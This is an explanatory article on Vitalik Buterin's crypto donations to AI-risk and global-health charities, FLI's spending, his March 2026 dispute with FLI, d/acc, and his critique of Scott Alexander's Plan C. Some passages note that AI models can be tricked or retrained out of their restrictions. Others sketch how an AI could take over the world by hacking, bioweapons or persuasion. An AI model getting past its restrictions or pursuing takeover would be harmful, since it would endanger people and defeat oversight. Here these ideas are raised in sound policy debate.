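| GiveWell, which recommends charities, mostly in global health | 13,292 | $55.4 million |
| MIRI | 1,050 | $4.4 million |
| Charter Cities Institute, which promotes new cities with their own rules | 500 | $2.1 million |

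A headline on the EA Forum put the GiveWell gift at $54 million, so the price probably moved a little between transfers. Buterin also gave away newer tokens whose market value was far less reliable. He gave tokens nominally worth about $1 billion to CryptoRelief, a Covid-19 relief fund for India, and others nominally worth about $330 million to the Methuselah Foundation, which works against ageing.

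Some effective altruists, who try to do as much good as possible with limited resources, think they may have prompted these gifts. Several people in online investing groups had noticed the tokens in Buterin's wallet and tried to reach him directly and through people closer to him. He donated less than two days after they started their Facebook threads. One of them, Greg Colbourn, thought they might well have had some influence but was not sure they could claim credit.

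The timing is weak evidence, because Buterin had his own reasons to hurry. He has said he acted very hastily because India's emergency was acute and the tokens could have lost 90% of their value the next day. He also already knew MIRI, which he had supported in 2017.

### The Shiba Inu tokens

The makers of Shiba Inu (SHIB), a dog-themed cryptocurrency, had sent Buterin a large part of its supply without asking, so that they could advertise that he owned half of it. According to BitcoinEthereumNews' *Shiba Inu's shib created a $1 billion AI war chest*, a repost of a CoinDesk article, his holding reached a book value of more than $1 billion, and he rushed to sell before the price collapsed. He had to call his stepmother in Canada, who read him a 78-digit number from a paper in his closet, and he added it to another 78-digit number he had with him. The sum was presumably the wallet's key, split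 so that neither number alone was enough to steal the money.

Buterin sold what he could for ether and gave about $50 million to GiveWell. He then split the remaining SHIB equally between CryptoRelief and FLI. CryptoRelief spent part of its half on medical infrastructure in India and passed part to Balvi, Buterin's research initiative.

Buterin expected FLI to get only $10–25 million for its half. Few people were buying SHIB, so a large sale would drive down the price before it was finished. InfluenceWatch, a website that profiles advocacy groups, lists the FLI gift at $665.8 million, which is best read as the tokens' market value, not the cash FLI received.

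Accounts differ on how much cash FLI got from the gift. Particle News, a news aggregator, gives about $500 million for FLI and CryptoRelief together. BitcoinEthereumNews and Bitcoinist's *Vitalik Buterin's SHIB Gift Backfires?*, which both covered Buterin's own statement in detail, give about $500 million for FLI alone. BitcoinEthereumNews adds that CryptoRelief got a similar sum from its half.

The higher total is more credible because it comes from the donor. It also fits Buterin's statement in a 2024 80,000 Hours interview that the largest share of his Shiba donations had gone to global public health, since an equal split plus the gift to GiveWell would produce that result. Still, $500 million is his figure for a sale that FLI carried out, and FLI does not give an amount on its finances page.

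Only part of this money counts as giving to reduce AI risk, because the plan FLI had shown Buterin also covered biological and nuclear dangers, promoting peace, and helping people find the truth when others are trying to mislead them.

### What FLI did with the money

According to InfluenceWatch, FLI turned most of the gift into an endowment and put the rest into a multi-year grants programme. Particle News reports that the programme is worth $25 million. FLI also set up the Vitalik Buterin Fellowships in AI Existential Safety, for doctoral and postdoctoral researchers who study how to prevent AI from causing an existential catastrophe. The researcher Daniel Filan announced the fellowships on the EA Forum.

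The endowment now pays for nearly everything the Future of Life Institute (FLI) does. FLI received only $85,000 from individual and new donors in 2024, when it spent about $17 million. In 2025 it spent $46.2 million, again mostly from the endowment. The 2025 amounts below come from FLI's *Finances*, based on audited accounts. The 2024 amounts are that year's total multiplied by the approximate, unaudited percentages in an earlier version of *Finances*.

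| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Grants to other organisations | $8.3 million (49%) | $26.7 million (58%) |
| Contractors and professional fees | $2.2 million (13%) | $6.5 million (14%) |
| Media and outreach | $1.9 million (11%) | $5.8 million (13%) |
| Personnel | $3.4 million (20%) | $5.0 million (11%) |
| Events, travel, office and other | $1.2 million (7%) | $2.2 million (5%) |
| Total | $17 million | $46.2 million |

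If FLI did realise $500 million, that sum would last almost eleven years at the 2025 rate, before any investment returns.

### The statement of March 2026

On March 13, 2026, Buterin set out his differences with FLI in a post on X. EtherWorld's *Vitalik Addresses Online Claims About His FLI Donation* quotes him as saying he wrote it because people often connected him with FLI's policy work. He did not want anyone to take the donation as an endorsement of all FLI's positions.

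His main complaint was that after he donated, FLI began relying mainly on cultural and political action, which he considered quite different from the plan it had shown him. He feared that such well-funded political campaigns could produce solutions that were "both authoritarian and fragile", even if nobody intended that.

His example was protection against engineered diseases. According to Bitcoinist, he said FLI's main approach was to build restrictions into AI models and DNA-synthesis machines so that they refuse dangerous requests. He called this fragile because users can trick a model into ignoring its restrictions or retrain it to remove them. People who relied on such restrictions alone might want to ban open-source AI, since nobody can enforce limits on a model that anyone can modify. They might then support letting a single "good-guy" company dominate the world and stop others from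 catching up. Buterin thought this would make the rest of the world an enemy.

He also objected that governments usually exempt their national security agencies from restrictions on dangerous technology, even though these agencies are often a source of the danger.

According to Buterin, FLI made the change because it believed artificial general intelligence, meaning AI about as capable as people across most tasks, was approaching quickly. It also believed it had to act aggressively to counter the lobbying budgets of large AI companies. FLI did not immediately respond to CoinDesk's questions about the donation and Buterin's concerns.

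FLI's spending gives some support to Buterin's description. Spending on media and outreach roughly tripled between 2024 and 2025, but so did grants, and media's share of the total hardly changed. The breakdown doesn't show how much went to politics, because grants and contractors' fees may pay for research or campaigning. It also begins in 2024, so it doesn't show what FLI did before the change.

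There is no sign that the Future of Life Institute (FLI) broke a condition of Buterin's gift, which it describes as unconditional. FLI says that Buterin, its largest donor by far, has no formal or informal role in its decisions. It says the endowment guarantees its independence, and it refuses money from governments and AI companies. Buterin did not claim a right to direct FLI's policy, and he had raised his concerns privately several times before he published them.

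Buterin still praised FLI's support for a "pro-human" declaration on AI that had backers across the political spectrum and in America, Europe and China. He also welcomed its research on how to prevent AI from concentrating power.

Buterin was uneasy about politics before the dispute. In the 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, he recalled that effective altruists had once avoided controversial politics because rival campaigns mostly cancel each other out. He criticised Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX, for large political donations that he called "unilateral". He also warned people in AI safety not to assume that being right entitled them to do things they would not accept from anyone else.

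### d/acc

Buterin's alternative is d/acc, which he introduced in November 2023. The name plays on e/acc (effective accelerationism), a movement that wants to develop technology as fast as possible. The "d" can stand for defensive, decentralised or differential. In *My techno-optimism*, Buterin was enthusiastic about technology in general but warned that AI is fundamentally different and needs unusual care. The cryptocurrency news site Unchained quotes him as objecting even then to plans "giving a small group of people extreme and opaque power".

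Buterin (2025), in *d/acc*, described the core idea as building technology that makes defence easier than attack, without handing more power to central authorities. He thinks these aims support each other. Free and decentralised societies do best when people can defend themselves easily. Where attack is easier, he expects a period of conflict that ends in rule by the strongest. He defended each part of the idea by considering what would happen without it:

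- If people speed up technology without favouring defence, the world remains at constant risk of catastrophe, or of someone who takes permanent control while posing as its protector.
- If they build defences under central control, the centre may itself be the danger. He suggested that research funded by major governments may have caused the Covid-19 pandemic.
- If they try to stop progress, they lose its benefits, and whoever cheats gets ahead.

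He applied this to AI by asking how an AI system might take over the world. It could hack computers, create a plague, or persuade people to trust it or to distrust one another. Better computer security, protection against disease and tools for judging information would each block one of these attacks, whoever was behind it. He imagined an outbreak in 2042 in which most people already breathe filtered air and carry testers that can detect a new virus. When a test is positive, enough of them wear masks or stay at home that the disease dies out within two months.

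Particle News reports that Buterin recently allocated about $40 million to work of this kind, including secure hardware, stronger cybersecurity and early detection of pandemics. If the figure is right, it is less than a tenth of what FLI raised by selling his gift. The money is only partly for reducing AI risk, since most of these defences would also help against human attackers and natural diseases.

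The criticism of d/acc that Buterin found most compelling came from people in AI safety. They argued that human-level AI might be only three years away, and superintelligence another three years after that. That would be too little time to build all these defences, so someone would also have to slow down the dangerous work. Buterin responded with two possible policies.

He would start by making users legally liable for the harm they cause with AI. The companies that develop it or offer it as a service might be liable too. He also suggested making the owners of hacked equipment liable, which would give everyone a reason to improve their security.

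If liability proved too weak, he would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for one or two years. Industrial AI chips would stop working unless they received three signatures each week from major international bodies, including at least one with no military ties. The same signatures would work for every chip, so nobody could keep one country's machines running while shutting down the rest. This partly addresses his worry about military exemptions.

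He considered both policies temporary, because anything possible on a supercomputer would probably be possible on a laptop five years later. The time gained would have to be used to build better defences.

The pause makes his disagreement with FLI narrower than it first appears. Governments would have to require the chips, inspect them and agree on who signs, and AI companies would have reason to lobby against these rules. Someone would need to campaign for such a system, which is close to FLI's argument for political action. He and FLI differ more over which rules are safe to demand and how much any rule can do without defences to support it.

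Buterin told 80,000 Hours in 2024 that he put the chance of a terrible outcome from AI, such as extinction, at 8–9%, down from about 10% a year earlier, mainly because progress had been slower than many people expected. He can hardly rely on that reason now, since in November 2026 he described AI as progressing rapidly and cited the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

### Plan C

That remark comes from his most recent essay on AI risk, a reply to Scott Alexander, a blogger he has admired since his teens. *Against SURA* (Alexander, 2026) criticises "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness" (SURA), the view that AI companies and employees who care about safety should stop work regardless of what others do. Alexander's first choice, Plan A, is a global pause, ideally lasting decades. His backup, Plan C, is for the leading companies that take alignment seriously to get as far ahead as they can if no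 global pause is possible. Shortly before superintelligence, they would pause together, use their lead for alignment research, and release the resulting system just before their rivals caught up.

Alexander calls this dangerous but finds it hard to think of a better plan for a world that cannot stop the race. The companies would pause late because almost-superintelligent systems could make their alignment research more useful.

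Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, replied that Plan C works much like the openly nationalist case for racing ahead. In both, people who believe they are the good side build something dangerous before the bad side can. He holds that people should act in ways that would make the world better if everyone did the same, a principle he learned partly from Alexander's writing. He argues that Plan C fails this test because others can be just as convinced that they are the good side. According to EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* (2026), he argued that several laboratories following the plan could see one another as threats and start an arms race. He also doubted that their safety promises would survive the competition.

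The essay develops the fear he had expressed about FLI in March, that focusing on restrictions could end with support for one dominant company. He instead proposes combining publicly available models with widely shared defences, cryptographic checks and international oversight. EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026) also mentions splitting up a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, presumably so that no single group controls the whole model.

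Buterin said he had only medium confidence in his argument. Alexander meant Plan C for a world with a few months to spare and no global pause, and international oversight would be hard to arrange in that time. Open models could also shorten the lead Alexander wants to use for alignment. Buterin sees a shorter lead as an advantage because no company would be far enough ahead to decide for everyone else.
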